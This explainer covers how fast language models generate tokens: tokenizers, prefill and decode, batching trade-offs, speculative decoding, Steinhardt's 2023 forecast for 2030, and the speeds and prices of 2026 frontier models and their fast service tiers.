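# How many tokens per minute future frontier AI models could generate: extrapolating from current inference speeds

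## What does "tokens per minute" measure?

A large language model continues a prompt one piece of text, or token, at a time. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats. The model's speed is usually measured in tokens per second or tokens per minute. Companies quote this rate when they sell access to their models, and forecasters extrapolate it to estimate how quickly AI systems might reason or do research in, say, 2030.

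Tokens per minute can measure either how fast a model generates a single answer or the total output of a machine or company across everyone it is serving at that moment. The two figures can differ by a factor of thousands, and an operator can often raise one only by lowering the other.

### Tokens and tokenizers

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it and joins the output tokens back into text. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into the six tokens "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token.

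Tokenizers differ because developers train them on different text and with different methods. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, training starts from very short strings and keeps merging pairs that often occur together until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common strings end up as one token and rare ones as several. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, from essays to computer code. For most kinds of text, the number of characters per token varied by 20 to 50% between the highest and lowest tokenizers, and for numbers and emojis it varied by 100%. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in Google's Gemini and nine in Meta's early Llama models.

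Roberts and colleagues call the rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word an oversimplification. Over the 10,000 most frequent English words, the tokenizers of DeepSeek and Mistral average closer to 0.6 words per token, while those of Claude and Gemini stay well above 0.75 for the more common half of the list. An error of a fifth hardly matters in a rough forecast several years ahead, but it can change which of two competing products looks faster.

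Other languages deviate further from the rule. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares the same sentences in several languages and reports that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English under GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many under the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

A company can also change its tokenizer between models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, a prompt now comes to roughly 30% more tokens than on earlier Claude models. The launch announcement, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, gave a range of 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. If output grows by the same 30%, a newer Claude model writing 50 tokens per second produces as much text as an older one writing about 38.

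Reasoning models generate hidden tokens to work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI counts and bills these tokens as output. A model can therefore generate tokens at full speed for a minute while the user sees no text.

### What happens during one request

A model produces each token through a long calculation on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into many smaller parts, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how many tokens the world's AI chips can produce.

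These calculations mostly run on GPUs, chips that combine many arithmetic units with fast memory. Their speed depends on arithmetic speed, the number of operations the chip performs per second, and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move from memory to the arithmetic units. The reference machine in Epoch AI's estimate is an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs that can move 576 terabytes per second. Kimi's weights, at half a byte each, fill about 500 gigabytes, so the rack can read the entire model once in a little under a millisecond if it reaches its full rated bandwidth.

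A request begins with prefill, when the machine processes the prompt. The whole prompt already exists, so the machine can process all its tokens in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic is therefore the bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that the arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt would take about one millisecond on the rack at its rated speed.

Prefill fills the KV cache (short for "keys and values"), which stores intermediate results for every token so far. The model reuses these results to generate later tokens, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. For the 8,000-token prompt, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes.

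Prefill ends when the model produces the first output token. Time to first token is measured from when the user sends the request, so it also includes network delay and any wait in a queue. On a busy service, it can therefore be far longer than prefill.

In the next phase, decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each token, the machine reads the weights and the request's KV cache, does fairly little arithmetic, picks a token and adds an entry to the cache. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this phase, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

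Decode is serial because the choice of each token depends on all the tokens before it (*AlignedServe*, 2026), so a second computer cannot start on page two of an answer while the first is still on page one. As a result, "decoding K tokens takes K serial runs of the model" (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, 2022).

A model cannot generate several tokens at once, but it can check several candidates at once. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as the key to speculative decoding, which partly gets around the limit. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, then the large model checks them all in a single run and discards everything from the first rejected token onwards. The large model's runs still happen one after another, but fewer are needed because each can yield several tokens. Leviathan and colleagues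 show a 38-token sentence that needed only nine runs of the larger model. In their timed tests on a model with 11 billion parameters, the method made generation two to three times faster without changing the probabilities of the outputs.

The wait for the first token and the pace of decode together determine how long a user waits for the complete answer. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, combine them in one formula:

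average speed = output tokens ÷ (time to first token + output tokens × time per token)

Suppose the first token takes two seconds and each token after that takes 20 milliseconds. A reply of 100 tokens then averages 25 tokens per second, and a reply of 6,000 tokens averages 49. Single-stream speed, the rate at which one request receives tokens once output begins, is 50 tokens per second in both cases.

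Published figures do not all use the same definition. Artificial Analysis, a company that regularly times commercial models, changed its headline measure on 3 November 2026. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the company now measures output speed from when it sends the request, so the figure includes the time to first token, which the earlier measure left out. It also stopped counting all output with one OpenAI tokenizer and now accepts each provider's own count. These changes could alter a model's figure in November without any change in the model.

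### One stream and all streams together

Suppose a machine is serving 100 requests at once and each receives 50 tokens per second. Its total throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, yet no user sees more than 50. In minutes, that is 300,000 tokens for the machine and 3,000 for each user. Multiplying by 60 converts seconds to minutes, and the three-quarters rule gives a rough figure in English words:

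| Tokens per second | Time per token | Tokens per minute | Words per minute (approx.) | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 600 | 450 | 864,000 |
| 50 | 20 ms | 3,000 | 2,250 | 4.3 million |
| 100 | 10 ms | 6,000 | 4,500 | 8.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 60,000 | 45,000 | 86 million |

Hardware tests can record both quantities in one session. Artificial Analysis' *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test that starts with a single request, then runs 2, 4, 8 and so on at the same time, until adding requests no longer increases total output. At each level, the testers record the system's total output and the median speed per request.

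Serving many requests on one machine lets them share the work of reading the model's weights. The number of requests that share a decode step is the batch size. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for metering AI services, models a step in terms of the data it moves. In this model, the machine reads the weights once per step regardless of batch size, but reads a separate KV cache for each request, so a larger batch reduces the amount of weight data read per request.

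Epoch AI's figures for Kimi show how much this saves. With 100 requests in the batch, each with a context of about 8,500 tokens, each token's share of the weights is 5 gigabytes, and the request's own cache adds nearly 0.3. With 800 requests, the total falls to 0.9 gigabytes. The rack costs the same per hour either way, so by this count each token is almost six times cheaper.

The larger batch that produces that saving also slows output for each user. The machine has to read 800 caches at every step instead of 100, so each token takes about 37% longer. Once the arithmetic units are fully busy, a larger batch no longer increases total output and only divides it among more users. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at around 870 simultaneous users per rack for prompts of 8,000 tokens, and at 130 for prompts of 25,000. These numbers assume ideal hardware. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark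 results, the machines achieved only about 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds on every token.

In Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture, Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, compares the process to a railway timetable. A train leaves every 15 to 20 milliseconds, carrying the requests that are ready. If it is full, the rest wait for the next one. Each request gets one token per trip, so with 2,000 requests aboard and about 64 departures a second, the system produces 128,000 tokens per second, or 64 per second for each request.

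An operator that promises quick responses may have to leave some of this capacity unused. Lian and colleagues measured the loss on eight Nvidia GPUs running a 32-billion-parameter model with contexts of about 64,000 tokens. With no limit on waiting times, throughput peaked at 5,130 tokens per second across 128 sessions, or about 40 per session. They then split long prompts into pieces so that new requests would not hold up answers already in progress. The peak fell to 4,260 tokens per second with moderately sized pieces, which are closer to commercial practice, and to 2,050 with the smallest pieces.

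Those tests used automated agents that sent each new request as soon as the last one finished. When the researchers spaced the requests out as human users would, the moderate setting reduced throughput only slightly, from 6,030 tokens per second to 5,920. Providing quick responses reduces throughput much more on a fully loaded machine than on one with spare capacity.

Single-stream speed determines how long one chain of reasoning takes. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of 90,000 tokens takes half an hour. Total throughput determines how much work can be done at once. The machine with 100 streams finishes 100 such chains in the same half hour, or 9 million tokens in all. Adding a second machine would double the number of chains, but each would still take half an hour. Doubling the single-stream speed would cut that time to 15 minutes.

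Neither figure includes the time a model spends waiting for other software. AI agents often stop writing to run a program or search the web, and Artificial Analysis leaves those pauses out of its speed measurements. If an agent spends half its working time paused, doubling its token speed would cut the total time by only a quarter.

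## How was the 2023 estimate for a 2030 model made?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* on 7 June 2023. It forecasts the skills of the best language models in 2030, how many copies a company could run and how fast each copy would be. His median estimate for speed was five times the rate of human thought, which he put at 380 words, or 500 tokens, per minute. Each copy would therefore write about 2,500 tokens per minute, or 42 per second.

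This is the speed of a single stream when the operator runs its GPUs for the highest total throughput. Steinhardt argued that the operator could raise a single copy to 125 times human speed or more by accepting less total throughput.

### First-order forecasting

Steinhardt also used the essay to argue for first-order forecasting, which starts with a measured rate of change, extends it into the future, and then adjusts for reasons why progress might speed up or slow down. People often look at the best current systems instead and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He calls this zeroth-order forecasting and expects it to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. The names come from calculus, where a zeroth-order approximation uses only a quantity's current value and a first-order one also uses its slope.

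To forecast training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, Steinhardt started from a published projection of 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2030, which was based on more than 500 past models. The forecasting site Metaculus had a lower figure, 2.3 × 10²⁷. He took the geometric mean of the two, about 10²⁸, and then considered how a shortage of training text might change what developers did with that compute. He used the result in estimating that all copies of the model together could do 1.8 million human-equivalent years of work.

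For speed he had no record of comparable length, so he began with a measurement of the models of the day.

### The counting test

Lev McKinney ran the essay's speed tests in early April 2023 by asking models to count from 1 to n, with n ranging from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100. Because a number can take several tokens, McKinney stopped each run once the model had produced n tokens, and recorded the time.

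To keep the time to first token out of the result, Steinhardt and McKinney fitted a straight line to the times, a linear regression with a constant term:

response time = start-up delay + time per token × number of tokens

The slope of the line gives the single-stream speed. Pungas applies the same formula to GPT-4 in *Speeding up LLM responses*, a set of slides for software developers. A 500-token reply took about 1 second to start and another 47 seconds to write.

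The method depends on the line being straight. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues checked this in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023), a month before Steinhardt's essay appeared. On GPUs they controlled, a straight line accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in response time for every model they tested. Through commercial APIs, which let customers' programs send requests to a company's models, it accounted for between 92% and 99.7%. The slope is therefore meaningful, though noisier when measured through a commercial API.

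McKinney tested two OpenAI models through the company's API. He also ran seven models from the Pythia family on a single Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. *Pythia* (2023) introduced these open models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to help researchers study how models change with size and training.

| Model | Tokens per minute | Time per token | Multiple of human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
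| GPT-4 | 493 | 122 ms | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,641 | 37 ms | 3.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 1,801 | 33 ms | 3.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2,659 | 23 ms | 5.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 4,568 | 13 ms | 9.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 7,040 | 8.5 ms | 14 |
| Pythia 410M | 11,039 | 5.4 ms | 22 |
| Pythia 160M | 21,580 | 2.8 ms | 43 |
| Pythia 70M | 31,809 | 1.9 ms | 64 |

In April 2023, GPT-4, then the most capable model, generated text at almost exactly the speed Steinhardt assumed for human thought. GPT-3.5-turbo was more than three times faster, so speed already varied widely among one company's models.

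### How speed fell with size

The Pythia models ran on the same GPU with the same software, so they are the cleanest comparison in the data. Steinhardt found that a model k times larger was about k^0.6 times slower. A model twice the size was about 1.5 times slower, and one ten times the size was about four times slower.

If reading the weights from memory took up all the time, the exponent would be 1, and doubling a model's size would halve its speed. The small models were far from that limit. The 70-million-parameter model has about 0.14 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter, which the faster version of the A100 can read in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but each token took 1.9 milliseconds. Most of that time probably went on fixed overheads, such as starting the many small calculations in each layer. For the 12-billion-parameter model, reading the weights should take about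 12 of the measured 33 milliseconds. As models grow, the fixed overheads matter less, so the exponent should move closer to 1. It was already about 0.63 between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters.

Software accounts for some of the remaining gap. Steinhardt noted that Nvidia had reported about 80 tokens per second, or 4,800 per minute, for a model similar to Pythia 6.9B on one A100. That is nearly twice McKinney's figure.

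The rule is also little help for models too big for one GPU. Narayanan and colleagues estimated speeds for two models from the company AI21 on A100s with identical software. The larger had 178 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs, while the smaller had about a tenth as many parameters and ran on one. The larger took only 1.7 times as long per token (64 milliseconds against 38). Anyone extending the Pythia line to a model with trillions of parameters has to assume a number of GPUs, which can affect speed as much as the model's size does.

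### From the measurements to a forecast

Steinhardt listed several reasons why future models might be slower. Larger models need more computation per token. Extra layers are a particular problem because they have to run one after another, while an operator can divide a wide layer among many GPUs. GPU arithmetic speed was also growing faster than memory bandwidth, so each GPU needed a larger share of the work to stay busy, which limits how finely an operator can divide a model.

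However, Steinhardt expected better hardware and a good deal of optimization to make models faster. A model might skip its later layers when a token is easy to predict, or use only part of the earlier text. Operators could also spread each calculation over many more GPUs than they did in 2023. He estimated that using more GPUs could alone make a single copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, 30 times faster than on one eight-GPU machine. Companies had a commercial reason to pursue such gains, since customers want a model that writes at least as fast as they can read.

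He spent more than ten hours on data about model sizes and GPU designs, and was still very unsure whether larger models would slow generation more than better GPUs would speed it up. He guessed that models would become noticeably faster than people, and set his median at five times human speed because he thought further speed would bring diminishing practical benefits from about that point. He gave a 50% chance to speeds between 0.5 and 20 times human speed, or 250 to 10,000 tokens per minute. That left a 25% chance that models would be slower than half of GPT-4's measured speed, and a 25% chance that they would be more than 20 times as fast as GPT-4. He warned that the range was probably too narrow because it left out unexpected developments.

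The speed forecast is only partly first-order, because Steinhardt measured the current level and weighed reasons for change but did not fit a past rate of change and extend it. The available data would have made such an extrapolation hard. GPT-4 sped up from 493 tokens per minute in April to about 720 in the week before publication, according to tracking data he cites from the researcher Fabien Roger. Growth of 46% every two months, continued until mid-2030, would multiply the speed several million times. Over a longer period, however, speed fell from one model to the next. In autumn 2022, Narayanan and colleagues had measured GPT-3 at 30 milliseconds per token through OpenAI's API, or 2,000 tokens per minute. They used the fastest of repeated trials, which somewhat overstates GPT-3's typical speed, but GPT-4 was still about four times slower in April.

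The essay's trends in hardware and model size also leave the 2030 speed uncertain. Steinhardt's table of Nvidia GPUs has memory bandwidth rising from 720 gigabytes per second in 2016 to 3,072 in 2022, or about 26% a year. Seven more years at that pace would multiply it by five, which happens to match his median. But under the scaling law he used to relate the best model size to the training budget, his compute projection implies a 2030 model with about 45 times as many parameters as GPT-3. By the Pythia rule, that makes it ten times slower. Combining the two trends gives half the speed of a GPT-3-sized model in 2023. If the operator also gets the full 30-fold gain from using more GPUs, the result is 15 times that speed. Steinhardt did not do this calculation, but it shows how someone extrapolating these trends could reach a range as wide as his.

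The argument from usefulness also has a weakness, because it depends on what people use the model for. At 2,500 tokens per minute, a model writes about six times faster than a skilled reader reads, so a person following the text gains nothing from more speed. This was a reasonable picture of how people used language models in 2023. Steinhardt observed that models could reason for only a few thousand tokens before getting stuck, which takes a minute or two at his median speed. But a chain of 90,000 hidden reasoning tokens would take 36 minutes, and a person waiting for the answer would benefit from more speed.

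### One week of data from busy servers

McKinney measured the OpenAI models during a single period in early April. Other tests from the same year give quite different speeds. *GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 API response time measurements*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reported 196 milliseconds per token for GPT-4, or about 306 tokens per minute. The same author later measured 94 milliseconds, or about 640 tokens per minute. GPT-3.5-turbo took 73 milliseconds per token from OpenAI but 34 from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

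Server load is one likely cause. Narayanan and colleagues sent growing numbers of simultaneous requests to an early Anthropic model, and response times rose by up to a factor of two. Even without extra load, some requests to AI21's models took three times as long as others of the same size. One of those models often responded more slowly than another with ten times as many parameters because its response times varied so much. Speeds measured through an API depend on the hardware, the software and other customers' requests as well as the model.

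Narayanan and colleagues dealt with the noise by repeating each request and fitting the line to the fastest times, since interference can only add delay. They also ran models of the same design on standard hardware. GPT-3 took 81 milliseconds per token on eight A100s with publicly available software, compared with the 30 milliseconds they had measured through OpenAI's API. Engineering that outsiders could not see had cut the time per token by nearly two thirds. As a result, OpenAI's API generated tokens from GPT-3 slightly faster than McKinney's single GPU did from Pythia 12B, which has about a fifteenth of the parameters.

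Speeds also changed sharply when OpenAI released new versions. On 7 November 2023, five months after Steinhardt's forecast, the forum author timed the new GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4-1106-preview) at 18 milliseconds per token, or about 3,300 tokens per minute, which was already above the forecast's median for 2030. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's essay reported that this model had run at around 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after release but later at only 1,200, and that the new version of GPT-3.5-turbo had dropped from about 6,000 to 3,000. In the forum thread *Is gpt4 turbo preview now slower than gpt 4?*, one user ran two trials of each model and got 12 tokens per second from GPT-4 Turbo and 18 from the older GPT-4, or roughly 740 and 1,070 per minute.

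The reader said such declines were common after OpenAI's releases. A plausible explanation is that a new model starts with few users and small batches, then each stream slows as customers move over and the batches grow. Steinhardt's forecast assumed servers running at maximum throughput, so the later speeds are the fairer comparison.

These swings of a factor of two or three matter when comparing one year's model with the next, but they are small relative to the forecast range, whose upper end is 40 times its lower end. A better measurement of GPT-4's speed would not have changed Steinhardt's median of 2,500, because he based it on human speed rather than GPT-4's.

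### An easy task and short texts

In ordinary decoding, counting works as a speed test because every model produces nearly the same output and an easy token takes as long to generate as a hard one. With speculative decoding, a small draft model can predict the next number almost perfectly, so the large model would accept nearly every proposal and generate tokens much faster than it would on difficult prose. The same test today could overstate the speed a customer gets on real work.

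Tests on practical tasks can give different results. Aider's *Speed benchmarks of GPT-4 Turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106* (2023) timed OpenAI's models on programming exercises for an open-source coding tool. GPT-4 Turbo responded 2 to 2.5 times faster than the June version of GPT-4, whereas the forum author had measured a fivefold improvement in time per token. Aider timed whole responses, including the start-up delay, and server loads may also have differed between the two tests. Aider also found that the March version of GPT-3.5 was faster than the June version that replaced it.

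In the counting test, the time per token stayed nearly constant up to the longest run, 1,900 tokens. It can rise in much longer texts as the KV cache grows. The start-up delay, or time to first token, also grows with longer prompts. Epoch AI measured it on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models for prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, repeating each length at least five times in shuffled order so that changes in server load would not distort the comparison. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the fitted delay rose from 1.3 seconds at about 50,000 tokens to 17.4 seconds at about 850,000. A regression like Steinhardt's puts this delay in the constant term, so the reported speed excludes it. If a model writes a 1,000-token reply at 50 tokens per second after a 17.4-second delay, the user waits about 37 seconds in total, an average of 27 tokens per second.

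## How fast do frontier models generate text now, and what does extra speed cost?

In autumn 2026, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic generated about 50 to 62 tokens per second at standard prices, or six to seven and a half times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. Customers can pay more to run some of these models much faster. OpenAI advertises up to 300 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra and up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

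OpenAI sells these speeds as service tiers priced per token. Standard is the default, and Fast and Ultrafast cost more. Batch and Flex cost half as much as Standard and suit work that can wait.

### Speeds from May to November

In May, Epoch AI spot-checked the speeds of four models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI companies. It set 35 tokens per second as a rough minimum for a model to feel acceptable to use. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, ran at or slightly below that speed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were somewhat faster.

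On 13 August, OpenAI introduced a tier that offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the Standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). This implies that Standard ran at about 54 tokens per second. The faster version runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keep the model's weights in on-chip memory. Cerebras's own announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), calls it 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at about 68 tokens per second.

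OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and soon added an Ultrafast tier that generates up to 300 tokens per second in Codex, its coding agent. According to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), this tier runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Customers therefore no longer need unusual chips to get several times the normal speed.

Astra's default speed also changed, rising in October from about 30 tokens per second to about 50. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a regularly updated page of test results, shows 50 to 54 depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. For the Fast tier, the cloud company Vercel reports a median of 84 on requests its customers send through its gateway. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* show similar default speeds for Anthropic's models from the same months.

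| Date (2026) | Model and tier | Tokens per second | Multiple of human baseline | Price relative to standard tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5, default | 30–35 | 3.6–4.2 | 1 | Spot check, Epoch AI |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7, default | 40–45 | 4.8–5.4 | 1 | Spot check, Epoch AI |
| May | Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 50–60 | 6–7.2 | 1 | Spot check, Epoch AI |
| August | Claude Fable 5, default | about 68 | 8 | 1 | Implied by Er |
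| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 6.4 | 1 | Implied by OpenAI |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to about 134 | 16 | 2 | 2.5 times Standard |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | – | Advertised maximum, OpenAI |
| By September | Claude Opus 5, default | 52.8 | 6.3 | 1 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | 36 | – | Advertised maximum, in Codex |
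| Autumn | GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 50–54 | 6–6.4 | 1 | Tests by Artificial Analysis |
| Autumn | GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 10 | 2 | Median of live traffic, Vercel |
| Autumn | Claude Fable 5.1, default | 62.2 | 7.5 | 1 | Tests by Artificial Analysis |

A dash means that the announcement of the tier gives no price per token.

All three companies have since released newer models, but the first reports on them cover price and ability more than speed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, but gives no output speed for either. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as the new Astra. Speed measurements often follow later. An early version of Artificial Analysis'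 *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gave the model's price and test scores but listed its speed as "N/A".

Default speeds range only from 30 to about 68 tokens per second, although the models come from three companies and probably differ a good deal in size. The speed of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varies by a factor of 14 between tiers. The default is therefore largely a commercial choice, in which a company picks a speed that most customers will accept and serves as many of them as it can on each machine. Anyone forecasting default speeds has to predict that choice as well as the hardware.

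### What customers pay for speed

On 30 July, OpenAI renamed its middle tier from Priority processing to Fast mode and made it faster for GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, according to its guide for developers. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists Sol at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That was twice the Standard price of $4 and $20 recorded in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Fast mode also doubles the price of GPT-6 Astra, from $10 and $50 to $20 and $100, according to OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

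GPT-5.5 costs $75 per million output tokens in Fast mode, 2.5 times the Standard price of $30. Anthropic first sold a fast mode for Claude Opus that was 2.5 times as fast at six times the standard price, and later cut the price to twice the standard rate.

One way to compare these offers is by the extra cost per hour saved. At 54 tokens per second, Sol takes 5.2 hours to write a million tokens, which cost $20. At 2.5 times that speed, it takes 2.1 hours and the tokens cost $40. The customer pays an extra $20 to save 3.1 hours, or about $6 per hour.

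That calculation uses the advertised maximum speed. OpenAI's service commitment for Sol in Fast mode is "99% > 80 tokens per second". At 80 tokens per second, Fast mode is only about 1.5 times as fast as Standard, and each hour saved costs $12.

| Offer | Speed multiple | Price multiple | Extra price per 1% of extra speed | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus fast mode, first price | 2.5 | 6 | 3.3% | $32 |
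| Claude Opus fast mode, later price | 2.5 | 2 | 0.7% | $6 |
| GPT-5.5 Fast, at committed speed | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8% | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast, at committed speed | 1.5 | 2 | 2.0% | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast, at maximum speed | 2.5 | 2 | 0.7% | $6 |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast, at median speed | 1.6 | 2 | 1.8% | $27 |

The Opus rows assume a default speed of 42.5 tokens per second, the middle of Epoch AI's range for Opus 4.7, and an output price of $25 per million tokens. Willison says Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million tokens, costs twice as much as Opus 4.5 to 4.8. The speed multiple in the Astra row is less certain than the others because it compares Vercel's live traffic with Artificial Analysis' tests.

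Even with that uncertainty, the speed a customer gets matters about as much as the list price. Sol's Fast mode is twice as good a value at its maximum speed as at its committed speed. Speeding up Astra costs more than speeding up Sol, mainly because Astra's tokens already cost 2.5 times as much, so doubling their price adds more dollars.

These figures count only output tokens, but the premium applies to input as well. That matters for coding agents, which reread large amounts of text before each short reply. For such work, Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, with 80% of the input charged at the lower price for cached text. The input for each million output tokens from Sol would then cost $28 in Standard mode and $56 in Fast mode. Including input raises the extra cost of Fast mode from $20 to $48, or about $15 for each hour saved at the maximum speed. For prompts above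 272,000 tokens, Astra's input price doubles and its output price rises by half. Fast mode then doubles both, to $40 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens.

A faster stream costs more per hour because it produces more tokens and each token costs more. An hour of continuous output from Sol costs about $4 in Standard and about $19 in Fast mode at the maximum speed, five times as much for 2.5 times the text. Someone with many independent tasks can get the same extra output for less money by running more Standard streams in parallel. Fast mode makes sense when a task is one long chain of steps and somebody is waiting for the result.

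OpenAI first offered Ultrafast without a public price. The tier is now available to all users of GPT-6 Astra through the API. In November, OpenAI also opened it to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan for GPT-6.2 Sol, and to those on the $500 plan for both Sol and Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so their cost per token depends on how much they use Ultrafast and on their plan's limits.

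At 300 tokens per second in Ultrafast, Astra writes a million tokens in just under an hour, compared with 5.2 hours in Standard. For customers who pay by the token, each $50 above the Standard price of those tokens works out at about $12 per hour saved. A price of six times Standard would come to about $59 per hour saved.

The hours saved also shrink as speeds rise. Moving Sol from Standard to the maximum speed of Fast mode saves 3.1 hours per million tokens. Moving it from there to 750 tokens per second saves only another 1.7 hours, even though this is the larger increase in tokens per second. A customer who values each hour equally should therefore pay less for each further gain in speed. The exceptions are uses where a delay of seconds matters. OpenAI's examples include voice conversations, checking financial transactions and diagnosing a system failure while it is happening.

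### Why published speeds disagree

Some of the differences come from how companies advertise speed. "Up to" describes the best case, and a multiple depends on the baseline speed. Nvidia says Astra Ultrafast is up to eight times as fast as Standard. Since Ultrafast's maximum is 300 tokens per second, this implies a Standard speed of 37.5. But Astra's default speed was about 30 tokens per second before the October change and about 50 after it, so 300 was ten times the default before the change and only six times after. Unless Ultrafast also sped up, its advantage shrank because the default tier got faster.

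Er's comparisons have a similar problem. They set Sol Ultrafast's highest speed against Artificial Analysis's typical speeds for Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which works out at about 150 tokens per second. A fairer test would use typical speeds for both. Comparing token speeds also overstates how much sooner the work is done. Cerebras found that Sol finished GDPval, a set of professional tasks, 5.6 times faster under Ultrafast, well short of the 14-times difference in token speed.

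A model's speed can change from day to day with server load. Epoch AI warns that its spot checks "vary substantially over time", and it made them when the service was short of capacity. OpenAI says Fast mode is steadier than Standard at peak demand, but if a Fast customer's use rises too quickly, OpenAI may send the extra requests to Standard processing.

Vercel's median of 84 for Astra Fast comes from real traffic. Its gateway sends each request to whichever provider is available, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all sell Astra, so the median can mix different machines and software. It is useful to someone who buys through the gateway, but it doesn't measure how fast the model runs on any one company's servers.

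Reported speeds also depend on how speed is defined. Until November, Artificial Analysis excluded the initial delay from its measure of speed, but it now includes it. At its lowest reasoning setting, Astra takes 2.46 seconds to begin and then writes 50 tokens per second, so its speed for a 1,000-token reply is 50 tokens per second under the old definition and about 44.5 under the new one. Artificial Analysis' page for Astra is undated, but it uses a version of the company's intelligence index that had been replaced by mid-November. The speeds of 50 to 54 therefore probably follow the old definition, and would be slightly lower under the new one.

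Hidden reasoning causes larger gaps between a published speed and what a user sees. Artificial Analysis counts both the reasoning and the answer as output. If a model generates 54 tokens per second and spends three quarters of them on hidden reasoning, the user sees an average of only 13.5 tokens per second. The full 54 is the right number for forecasting how fast models think.

Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens in Codex as GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest reasoning setting. The two models write at nearly the same speed in Standard, so Astra would spend about a third as long writing. The reasoning setting also affects how many tokens a model uses. Astra runs at 50 tokens per second at its lowest setting and 54 at its highest, but the average task costs four times as much at the highest setting,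 mostly because the model writes more. Using fewer tokens does not always save time, however. Keverenge reports that some early testers of GPT-6.2 described models that got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing the work.

Some very fast products are smaller models. OpenAI acknowledges that before Ultrafast, customers who wanted instant responses usually had to choose a smaller or more specialized model, such as its coding model Codex-Spark. The speeds of such models are poor evidence of how fast frontier models run, and a chart that mixes the two will exaggerate progress.

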